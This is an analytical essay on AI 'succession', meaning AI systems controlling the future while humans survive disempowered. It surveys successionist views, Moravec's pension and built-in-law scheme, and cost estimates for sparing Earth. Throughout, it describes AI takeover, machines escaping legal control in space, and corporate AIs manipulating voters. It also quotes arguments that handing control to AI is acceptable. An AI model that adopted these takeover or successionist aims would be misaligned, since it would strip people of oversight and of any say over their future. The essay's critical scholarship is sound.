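# Succession without extinction: AI inheriting control while humans survive

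## What does it mean for AI to take over the future while humans survive?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), succession means the passing of control over the long-run future from humans to AI systems, called the successors. Most people who write about succession have in mind superintelligence, usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. No such system exists yet. If one did, whether humans kept control of it would be a separate question from whether they survived.

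Losing control to AI systems is different from being killed by them. Gorillas, for example, have survived even though humans have decided for centuries where they may live. Discussions of AI risk often treat loss of control and extinction as the same outcome, so a story that begins with AI systems escaping human control ends with everyone dead.

Succession could happen through a takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes, or a handover, in which humans give control away. Humans might decide on a handover, or it might happen by default as they leave one task after another to machines until they can no longer take the work back, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who opposes succession, allows that a far wiser humanity might one day choose some handover after long reflection.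 He distinguishes this from a "handover to moloch", where Moloch is a nickname for competition that drives everyone to a result nobody wanted. Neither a takeover nor a handover implies by definition that anyone dies.

### Control and survival

Asking separately whether AI systems control the long-run future and whether humans are alive gives four combinations.

| | Humans are alive | Humans are extinct |
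|---|---|---|
| **AI systems do not control the future** | Governments, firms and voters use very capable AI as a tool and can switch it off. | An engineered virus kills everyone before anybody has built a machine that could carry on alone. |
| **AI systems control the future** | Successors run the economy and expand into space, and they leave people a protected Earth. | An AI system kills everyone to clear the ground for its factories. |

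In succession without extinction, humans survive but are disempowered, meaning they can no longer shape or reverse what happens to them collectively. They may be rich or poor, and treated kindly or harshly, but they have no way to change the arrangement if they come to dislike it.

The divisions in the table are less sharp than they look. Extinction means the death of every human being, so a takeover that killed seven billion people and spared the rest would still fall in the left-hand column. The table also describes a single moment. If successors keep humans alive for a century and then stop, the outcome moves from one cell to another, so anyone who argues that humans would survive the loss of control needs to specify for how long. Machines that faithfully carried out an extinct humanity's last instructions belong in the bottom row because no living person could correct them, though someone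 might object that humanity would still control the future through them.

Uploads are the hardest case to classify. An upload is a working copy of a human mind run on a computer. Nobody has made one, but Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". If every biological human died and a billion uploads kept running, some people would say that humanity had survived in a new form, and others that recordings had replaced it. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, takes the second view. Torres applies the term "pro-extinctionists" both to people who hope to merge with machines or upload themselves and to people who would let newly built AI systems displace humanity, and describes their disagreement as one about which replacement is best. Whether an upload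 counts as a surviving human is a question about personal identity, which can't be settled with the grid.

### Why survivors may still be part of an existential catastrophe

Standard definitions of existential catastrophe include outcomes that people survive. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both treat extinction as one of several forms of existential catastrophe. Ord's other forms are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

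Suppose successors leave ten million people on one continent, healthy and well fed, and take everything else. These people can marry, paint and hold elections on local matters, but they cannot settle another planet or alter the successors' aims, and their grandchildren cannot undo the bargain if they regret it. Humanity permanently loses the chance to do almost everything it might have done over the next billion years. If the successors then fill the rest of the universe with something worthless, the loss of potential is nearly as large as if the ten million had died too. A world with living, even contented, humans can therefore meet both definitions.

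Successionists can use Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe to support their view, because it refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AI systems built on Earth. If those systems went on to create a splendid civilisation, the potential of that life would not have been wasted, so under his definition neither the disempowerment of humans nor their extinction need be an existential catastrophe. Ord's "humanity" looks narrower, but he adds in a note that the word should include any new kinds of moral agent that humans create. On either definition, then, much depends on whether the successors are conscious, what they value and what they do with the future. Anyone who thinks that permanent disempowerment would be terrible however admirable the successors were needs a further argument, perhaps about freedom or consent.

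### What successionists say about the fate of living humans

Successionism is the view that a transfer of control to AI systems would be acceptable or good. This definition leaves open whether humans survive, but journalists and critics usually include extinction. Kulveit defines successionist ideologies as those that present the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes people who would hand the world over to AI "even if that means we go extinct". Her "even if" implies that extinction is an outcome successionists would accept rather than one they seek.

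Richard Sutton is probably the most eminent of them. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI or to humans augmented by AI is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and the most intelligent entities will gain resources and power over time.

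The four steps lead to a conclusion about who ends up with resources and power, and none of them addresses whether anybody dies. The successors could even be modified people. Sutton told Patel that the outcomes could be good or bad, but didn't say whether the good ones include ordinary humans. He also said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. That condition would rule out a takeover if he held to it, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because people can't refuse a change that will happen whatever they do.

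Elsewhere he has come closer to an answer, and the answers point in different directions. A writer for the Wall Street Journal, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, raised the possibility that AIs might decide to wipe out humanity and asked if he would be at peace with that. Sutton replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". In a 2023 talk on AI succession he used the sentence that AIs "could displace us from existence". The words are from a 1998 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was not much alarmed by the prospect, since he thought of the machines as humanity's children. (Moravec also imagined a comfortable retirement for the parents.)

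Yet Sutton also talks about humans and AI living together. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, an account of one of his talks from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports that he warned against holding AI agents to an inferior status and urged collaboration towards an inclusive future. His abstract for a lecture, *The future of AI*, recommends "decentralized cooperation" in place of central control based on fear. Humans can only cooperate with AI if they still exist, so these passages seem to assume that they survive, at least for a while. Sutton seems to have a firm view about control but not to have settled whether humans will survive.

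Sutton also thinks humans would give up less than they suppose. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who interviews scientists and policy people about what should come after humanity, titled his episode with Sutton *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs. That is true of most individuals, but some humans do control the bombs, and other humans have at times removed them from office. Under permanent disempowerment, no human could remove those in control.

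Faggella, the main organiser of successionist discussion, wants what he calls a "worthy successor", an expression that already appears in Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993). He defines it as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it, and not humanity, determine the future path of life. This definition is about control, so someone could accept it and still want every living person to have descendants and die of old age.

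Faggella's public remarks are harsher about humanity than his definition is. Vox reports that at a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, he told the audience it would be silly to try to preserve humanity as it is. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, perhaps not the best torch available. On Twitter, in a remark quoted by Kulveit, he called "dumb apes forever" a poor ending for life on Earth. Each time, he objects to the idea that the human form should be permanent. The torch comparison leaves open whether humans would survive after passing consciousness on.

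Some of his guests were blunter. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it was all right if humans did not survive, since AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. A biologist at the same table wanted humans to merge with AI and accepted that only a select group would make it through. Samuel names neither man, and two conversations over drinks are thin evidence about a movement, but they do show that some people who build these systems openly accept human extinction. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who was also there, disagreed. He had come to say that AI could remain "just a tool for us".

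Other well-known statements leave the matter open. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (a movement for building advanced AI as fast as possible), has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This expresses indifference to what minds are made of, but does not directly address the people now living. Larry Page, a founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for objecting to the idea that digital minds should take over.

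By October 2026, Musk was writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success condition "for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post. A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Musk to mean that he was ready to replace humans with machines. Marcus may be right, but the metaphor doesn't imply that humans would disappear, because a bootloader stays on the disk after it passes on control.

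Some people also expect, or would welcome, AI rule with humans alive under it, though most of them would not call themselves successionists. An employee of a large AI lab told the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that he saw no alternative to permanent human disempowerment under an AI that he hoped would be benevolent. This was not his preferred outcome, but it was "much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die. Teslo found this preference for disempowerment over extinction common in San Francisco. The essayist Scott Alexander goes further, at least in a thought experiment. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) reports his view that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit.

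People disagree about how far the companies share such views. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, and cited an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In a reply printed in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei said he believes no such thing and wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI.

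Torres calls the hope that ordinary humans could live on beside superior beings the "coexistence view", contrasts it with the "replacement view", and considers it confused and wholly implausible. Torres argues that such beings would have no reason to keep any humans, who would be useless to them and would use up resources they could put to other purposes. Torres is writing about posthumans descended from people, but the argument applies at least as strongly to AI successors. The argument is serious but incomplete. Its strength depends on how many resources keeping humans would take and on whether the successors cared about them even slightly, and showing that humans would be useless and inconvenient doesn't settle either question.

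If humans did survive, at least some of the usual objections to succession would need restating. Five of them are candidates:

- Succession would kill people, perhaps all of them.
- It would end the human line, so that nobody's descendants inherited anything.
- Those who lived would lose their freedom, because others would decide what they were allowed to do.
- Most people have not agreed to it and, as Kulveit observes, want their own children to inherit the future.
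- Humanity would lose the long-run future, including nearly everything beyond Earth that it might have reached.

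## What kinds of life have been proposed for the surviving humans?

How strong those objections remain depends on how the survivors would live. Over the past 160 years, writers have imagined them as domestic animals, pensioners, inhabitants of a reserve, a minority with legal rights, and software. These lives differ in comfort, but they differ more in why the successors would tolerate people, and each would probably end once that reason no longer applied.

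### Domestic animals and pets

The earliest version is in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863. Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist, applied Charles Darwin's theory to machinery less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and that these choices do for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors and would, over the ages, become the inferior race.

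Butler didn't expect humans to die out. He thought they would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live better than in their "present wild state". Machines would need people to build, fuel and repair them, and to break them up when they wore out. He compared this to humans' dependence on animals. If every animal in Great Britain except humans died and all foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, and machines would be at least as badly off if humanity disappeared. So he expected machines to treat people kindly, as a farmer treats livestock. Butler more or less admitted that he meant this kind of kindness, since he reassured his readers that machines could not eat them, and added that meat-eating had on the whole made animals happier.

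Butler saw that the arrangement might end, because machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce without help. He noted that machines already helped to make other machines, though he thought steam engines were a long way from reproducing as animals do. A machine industry that could build, fuel and repair itself would not need people to tend it. Horses are a discouraging precedent. Their numbers in industrial countries collapsed in the twentieth century, when tractors and lorries took over their work, even though people were as fond of them as before.

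It is hard to tell how much of the letter Butler meant. He ends it by calling for immediate war to the death against every machine, and says that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. In *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its machines, he included a treatise on the same theme. Its fictional author complains that many people seem ready to accept "so dishonourable a future" because they expect to be better off in it. He objects to humans' lower rank, which good treatment would not change.

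People often quote Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying in 1970 that humans, if they were lucky, might end up as the machines' pets. The quote comes from a Life magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a robot called Shakey. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him elsewhere in the article, on a forecast that a machine would reach average human intelligence within three to eight years. Since the remark about pets also rests on Darrach's account, it is safer to describe it as attributed to Minsky than as his considered view.

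Whoever coined it, the comparison with pets improves on Butler's in one respect. A farmer keeps a carthorse for its work, but people keep cats that have never caught a mouse. Humans could remain pets long after machines had stopped needing them, provided the machines liked having them around. The owner would still decide where the pets lived and whether they bred. (The philosopher Robert Sparrow has built an argument about freedom on this comparison.)

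### Moravec's pension for everyone

Hans Moravec, who thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, drew up the most detailed plan for looking after the surviving humans. He set it out in *The Age of Robots* and restated it with little change a year later in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec 1994). His book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999) has a chapter also titled "The Age of Robots", which shares some sentences with the essay, judging by the page-numbered quotations in *Disquieting transhumanism*, a mailing list post.

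The plan starts from a flaw Moravec saw in a fully automated economy. Suppose robots take over farming and manufacturing, and the displaced workers live by selling services to one another. Service workers can buy food today because people in farms and factories spend some of their wages on services. Robots don't buy services, so money would pile up in the automated industries and run short everywhere else. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with very cheap goods that nobody could afford.

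Shareholders would escape the problem, because an owner collects dividends whoever does the work. But Moravec doubted that a majority with votes would tolerate a small class of idle heirs. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, who ran the automation division of the American standards bureau, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec's own plan was for the government to tax robot companies, distribute the proceeds through the social security system, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. In a 1995 Wired interview with the writer Charles Platt, extracted in Elon University's database of predictions, he again said that a tax on corporations would give everyone social security for life. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing the retirement of "the entire original-model human race".

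He expected the pensioners to enjoy themselves. His models were the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do, and Switzerland, which he thought was rich and secure enough to withstand severe internal quarrels. He also argued that hunter-gatherers in a good climate could work for an afternoon and live on the results for days, so idleness would suit human nature better than office work does. He expected large cities and countries to be losing their purpose by about 2050. People would scatter into tribes, some living like the Amish and others trying all kinds of new ways of life, and each tribe would tax the companies that operated on its land.

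Moravec pointed out that companies can move, so a tribe that taxed them too heavily to fund the pension would drive them away and lose its income. His plan also implies a second limit, which he didn't spell out. If the pension starts at birth, every child is a new claimant for life, and a growing tribe can't cover the cost simply by raising the tax rate.

### How he meant to keep the machines obedient

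All of this depends on companies cleverer than any human continuing to pay. Moravec's first safeguard was that humans would vote and robots would not. He called the vote one of the few advantages people would keep, and he expected the main task of voters in the twenty-first century to be protecting their retirement benefits. He had few qualms about denying superior minds the vote, because an engineer could build a robot to enjoy its role, as evolution had done with worker ants. Sutton, who warns against holding AI agents to an inferior status, would presumably object.

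The second safeguard was that companies would depend on human customers for most of the income they needed to pay their taxes. Ordinary goods would be too cheap to earn much, so companies would have to keep inventing things that people wanted or go out of business. Human purchases would therefore steer the machines' development.

Moravec relied mainly on laws built into the machines. He imagined each corporate mind as having an immensely powerful part that would reason and plan, and a much simpler part that would score outcomes as good or bad and so determine the company's character. Lawmakers would write the rules into the simpler part, perhaps the whole of corporate law, including human rights, with weights to settle conflicts between rules. This would be an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. A company built this way would not want to cheat, but it might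 still interpret its rules creatively, so Moravec allowed for a period of adjustment to make the rules match their intent.

He also planned for the possibility that accident or malice might produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. Police clauses in the built-in law would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing to deal with it or by force. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make any company that grew too large split into competitors, so that no single machine could overpower all the others. Other rules would restrict the powers that companies could sell to individual people.

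People who wanted to become more than human posed a different danger, because corporate law would not bind them. Moravec's compromise let anyone on Earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human, including the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In exchange, they would receive enough money to set up a homestead in space and complete freedom there. He suggested that voters might let emigrants leave behind one copy of themselves, adjusted to prefer staying on Earth.

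Humans would formally keep control in this scenario, since they make the laws and the machines obey them, but they might lose it in practice well before anyone broke a law. Moravec expected companies to build increasingly accurate models of human psychology in order to sell things, and to manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He was describing shopping, but the customers are also the voters who set the taxes and write the rules. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of the book, describes the companies as owned "only nominally" by people. If the companies can shape voters' opinions, people might keep voting for centuries while having little influence over what is decided.

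Platt's more basic objection was that the police and antitrust clauses were a second set of rules for machines that had broken the first set. He suggested that the whole system was unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, according to Elon University's extracts. Moravec said that everything would depend on how people built the machines and wrote the corporate laws, and that this would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

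### Where the protection ends

Moravec explained how the plan would fail in space. High taxes and safety rules would push large or dangerous facilities off the Earth, while competition for customers would force companies to do research on an enormous scale. Space suits machines because they need no air, sunlight is plentiful, and a small "seed" colony landed on an asteroid could turn local material into a facility of almost any size. Companies would move their research divisions into the solar system and send new designs back to Earth. As long as the parent company on Earth was still trading and paying tax, its machines in space would remain subject to human law.

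In Elon University's account of the interview, Moravec says that when a company goes out of business and leaves its research division in space with nobody supervising it, the result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The abandoned machines would still have the old laws built in, but those laws would seldom apply because no humans or tax collectors would be nearby. The laws would also fade as the machines redesigned themselves without direction from voters. The emigrants who had given up being human would be there too, and they would never have had any built-in laws. Moravec called both groups "Exes", for ex-companies and ex-humans.

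Requiring a failed company's machines to shut themselves down might close part of this gap, but it would do nothing about the ex-humans, whose complete freedom was part of the bargain.

The Exes would then outgrow everyone else. Moravec wrote that the space frontier, being less restricted and more competitive, would develop faster than Earth's tame economy. An entity that fell behind would probably be eaten by another, which would take its matter, energy and useful ideas. He thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth before leaving to become Exes, and compared them to newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds.

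That passage concerns people who leave. For those who stay on Earth, the essay proposes extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, with law-abiding companies protecting Earth from whatever grew up in space. This defence seems unlikely to hold for long if, as the essay also predicts, the unrestricted machines develop faster than the obedient ones. Moravec was also optimistic because he thought Exes might stay decent. Long-lived minds with excellent memories would benefit from a reputation for honesty, and former companies might keep much of their old corporate law. But a good reputation is useful among parties who expect to deal with one another again, and it isn't obvious what people on a pension could offer a mind the size of a planet.

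The Exes might have no motive to bother Earth for a time, since the solar system contains plenty of unclaimed rock. Moravec's earlier essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* explains why this would change. As the machines spread, less and less of their territory would be undeveloped, and success would depend on making finer and finer use of the matter they already held. Earth would then be a large lump of badly used material. Two years after *The Age of Robots*, Moravec described to Platt a sphere of machine activity expanding towards Earth and transforming matter as it came. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, in a passage recorded by Elon University. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless" because people would not understand what was happening. The machines would remember humans with interest, as their ancestors.

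The arrangement was therefore temporary, as Moravec knew. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement "before we fade away". "Tame" superintelligences would support them for a while, but the future belonged to the "wild" ones, and he thought parents should bow out once they had nothing more to contribute. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, had already read him as predicting only temporary stability, with AIs in space leaving Earth alone for some time. Moravec never said how long. His section on the pensioners is set around 2050 and his section on the Exes begins at 2100, which would allow at least a couple of generations. But the dates are guesses, and he was too early about robots, expecting general-purpose ones to spread through factories and offices between 2000 and 2010.

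### The preserve

Moravec's plan contains a simpler arrangement that doesn't need the pension. Dangerous industry moves to space, the Moon may be off limits to anyone who would change its appearance, and people on Earth can live in ecological preserves if they like. Without the taxes and voting, Earth would be a territory that the successors leave alone. The Futurist reports that Moravec mused that robots might surpass people so far as to reduce them to the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve.

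A preserve requires less of the successors than a pension does. They only have to stay out and keep their pollution out, and don't have to produce anything for humans or obey them. The inhabitants also get less. They would have to grow their own food and settle their own disputes, and they couldn't vote out whoever moved the preserve's boundary.

### Tegmark's keepers and property owners

The physicist Max Tegmark set out twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn 2017) summarizes each in a sentence or two. In several of them, people live on among machines more powerful than themselves. In the "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Under the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The "protector god"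 also rules, but it intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in charge of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. In the "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together in peace because everyone respects property rights. The economist Robin Hanson has defended a similar arrangement. Humans do not survive in the "descendants" scenario, in which AIs replace them but give them a graceful exit, and people come to regard the AIs with a parent's pride.

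The protector god and the benevolent dictator differ mainly in whether people know that an AI rules them. If the hidden ruler governed well, its subjects might report more freedom than the dictator's subjects, but neither group could remove its ruler. In the libertarian utopia, the law protects humans, so nobody needs to be fond of them. As a minority, their security depends on the superintelligences continuing to find the law worth keeping.

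### Uploads

Other proposals would replace humans' biological bodies. Moravec thought a surgeon, or a robot with a trillion tiny fingers, could replace every part of a person, including the brain's neurons, with a superior artificial substitute. People could also move into computers and, as The Futurist puts it, live forever as data. Uploads would need electricity and hardware but no farmland, atmosphere or Earth. If they count as surviving humans, which the previous section left open, successors could dismantle the planet and still keep everyone who had lived on it.

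In Moravec's scheme, though, anyone who became an extensible machine would have to leave Earth as an Ex and compete with the other Exes. The Exes would continually redesign themselves and trade parts of their designs, and he expected that it would eventually be hard to tell which had once been people. An upload who refused to change would risk falling behind and being absorbed. He thought some might negotiate good terms for their absorption in advance, and compared them to graduates meeting company recruiters. An upload could escape the death of the body this way but lose their individual identity after enough revisions.

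Moravec's other route to survival as software doesn't require anyone to volunteer. He told Platt that far-future machines would be able to reconstruct human society in every detail by tracing atomic events backwards in time. They would re-create people many times over, so he concluded that everyone is probably already living in such a reconstruction. In remarks collected by Elon University, he said the robots are "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are". He offered no evidence that the physical traces needed for this would survive. Even if they did, the machines would be making replicas of people who had died, which might be little comfort to someone who hopes not to die.

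### The arrangements compared

Moravec, Butler and Tegmark's summariser say a lot about comfort but very little about birth rates, so the entries below on whether humans may multiply are mostly inferences from how each arrangement would work.

| Arrangement | Why successors keep humans | What humans may decide | Whether humans may multiply | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preserve** | They have no pressing use for the territory, or they value what lives there. | Their own affairs, inside the boundary. | Yes, up to what the territory can feed. | The successors run short of matter or space elsewhere. |
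| **Retirement** | Built-in laws oblige them to, and companies need human customers. | Taxes, corporate law and their own spending, for as long as votes still bind the machines. | Moravec set no limit, but each birth adds a pension for life. | Machines outside the law outgrow those inside it, or companies learn to steer the voters. |
| **Protected minority** | The successors find a shared legal order worth keeping. | What to do with their own lives and property, but not what the law is. | Yes, if they can support their children. | The successors rewrite the law, or humans lose or sell what they own. |
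| **Pets or zoo** | Humans are useful (Butler's version), likeable or interesting. | Very little. | The keeper decides, and Tegmark's zookeeper keeps only some humans. | The keeper loses interest or finds a substitute. |
| **Uploads** | They take up little room, they have historical interest, or they earn their keep. | Anything from everything inside a simulated world to nothing, depending on who controls the hardware. | Copying is easy, so the limit is the computing power available to them. | Someone deletes or alters them, or they revise themselves until nothing human is left. |

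## How much would it cost successors to keep humans alive?

Surviving humans would use sunlight and matter that successors could use for other things, and keeping Earth habitable might also slow the successors down. Torres expects losses like these to count against keeping ordinary people. School physics is enough to estimate most of them, and the estimates are very small for a patient successor.

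### Sunlight and body heat

At Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and Earth, with radius R, intercepts a disc of area πR². Earth's share of the Sun's light is therefore πR² ÷ 4πd², or (R ÷ 2d)². With R at 6.37 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, the share is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* as the share of the Sun's light a superintelligence would give up if it took all but Earth's.

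The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, and Yudkowsky multiplies this by eight billion people to get 800 gigawatts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth, and two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output.

Keeping a person alive takes more power than their body gives off as heat, because crops store only a small fraction of the light that falls on them and people also need clean air, water and buildings. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, at 100 kilowatts per person, the total is 800 terawatts. That is still less than half a per cent of Earth's sunlight and about two trillionths of the Sun's output.

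This assumes that the population stays near eight billion. If it grew by 1 per cent a year, human body heat alone would equal the Sun's entire output in about 3,400 years. Keeping humans alive takes relatively few resources only if the successors or the humans themselves limit the population.

### What solar collectors would do to Earth

Successors who wanted much more energy than Earth receives could build a Dyson swarm, a set of orbiting solar collectors that surrounds the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation might build one from the planet Mercury. Their machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and use the power to mine the planet and launch mirrors, which supply power for more mining. On their assumptions this takes 31 years, and most of the mass leaves Mercury in the last four. Earth would therefore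 have nearly normal daylight for most of the construction and lose it in the last few years.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argues that the biosphere will freeze once an AI encloses the Sun. A complete swarm of collectors would darken Earth and end farming by natural light, but whether Earth froze would depend on the swarm's design. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), a swarm must eventually radiate all the energy it consumes as waste heat, unless it sends energy away in another form, such as radio waves. If that heat left evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power as before, but as infrared, which plants can't use. The collectors could also beam their energy to factories elsewhere, a possibility that *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations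 with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) discusses. Earth would then get little heat and would freeze.

To prevent this, successors could leave a gap in the swarm. Its size is less obvious than Yudkowsky's figure suggests, because Earth moves. Suppose first that the Sun is a point of light. The collectors that shade Earth at any moment then make up 4.5 parts in ten billion of the swarm. A gap that served Earth all year would have to be a ring around the Sun, covering R ÷ d of the sphere, or about 43 parts in a million. The ring would be 4d ÷ R, or about 94,000, times the size of the momentary gap, so the claim that it is some 100,000 times larger is correct for a point-like Sun.

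The Sun, however, is 109 times as wide as Earth, and Earth receives light from its whole disc. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the rays bound for Earth pass through a circle about 430,000 kilometres in radius. Keeping that circle clear at any one moment would mean removing about 14 millionths of the swarm, and clearing a ring of the same width would mean removing 0.7 per cent. The ring is only about 540 times the area of the circle, but both are much larger than the simple calculation implies.

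Orbiting collectors also couldn't leave a ring permanently empty, because every free orbit lies in a plane through the Sun's centre and so crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per circuit. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors weigh about four kilograms per square metre, far too much to hover on the pressure of sunlight. Successors could instead turn each collector edge-on whenever it passed between Earth and the Sun, losing the 14 millionths.

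Successors would give up less energy if they let the collectors take all the light and sent some back. They would need to send Earth only its usual 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. If they used lamps that turned a third of the captured energy into suitable light, this would take about 1.4 parts in a billion of the Sun's output. Steered mirrors would waste less. Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is best read as the minimum for full daylight.

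Successors would also give up little by leaving Earth's matter alone. Half of Mercury's mass is enough to build Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors, and Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass.

### How much industry would overheat the planet

Fast-growing industry on Earth could make the planet too hot for people well before anyone enclosed the Sun. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warm body radiates heat at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and has an average surface temperature of about 288 kelvin (15°C). If industry adds H watts, the new temperature in kelvin is roughly 288 × (1 + H ÷ 1.2 × 10¹⁷)^¼.

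Humanity now uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, which directly warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases warm it separately, and currently by much more. The formula gives the following results for higher energy use.

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings needed | Added warming | Time at 1% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 6.6 | 1°C | 460 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10°C | 690 years |
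| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 74°C | 930 years |

Ten degrees of average warming would probably make large parts of the tropics deadly outdoors. Just over three more doublings would bring the average surface temperature close to the boiling point of water. The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as extra water vapour, that would bring these temperatures sooner. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) use their own models and reach a similar timescale, finding that at about 1 per cent growth a year, a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

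Machine industry might grow much faster than 1 per cent. If it doubled every year from today's level, its heat would warm the Earth by ten degrees in ten years and bring it near boiling a little over three years later. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than fusion reactors, because sunlight warms the ground anyway, but they would cover the land that people live on.

Successors who wanted to keep Earth habitable could limit industry there to about a hundred times today's energy use and do any further expansion in space. They could start that expansion without ruining Earth. The first square kilometre of solar panels in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would deliver about three gigawatts of useful power, roughly the output of three large power stations.

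The restriction would still delay successors if factories grew more slowly in space than on Earth. The delay is roughly the number of doublings moved off Earth multiplied by the extra time each one takes. If ten doublings each took three days longer in space, the delay would be a month. If each took a month longer, the delay would be ten months. If growth in space followed the five-year cycles that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for mining and placing mirrors, one additional cycle would add five years. Nobody knows which case is realistic, because that depends on machines that don't exist.

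### What a delay costs

Delay matters because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent from Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That distance shrinks by one light year for each year of delay. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of reachable space lost in a year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives the yearly loss as about one part in five billion. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach 4.1 billion bright galaxies. They don't publish a yearly rate of loss, but at Ord's rate, successors with such probes would lose about four galaxies every five years.

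| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 trillionths |
| 1 month | 17 trillionths |
| 1 year | 200 trillionths (0.2 billionths) |
| 5 years | 1 billionth |
| 31 years (the time to build the swarm) | 6 billionths |

Stars also burn fuel while a successor waits. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a year of unused sunlight is again about one part in five billion of what remains. Counting this loss might double the figures in the table, which makes little difference to estimates this rough.

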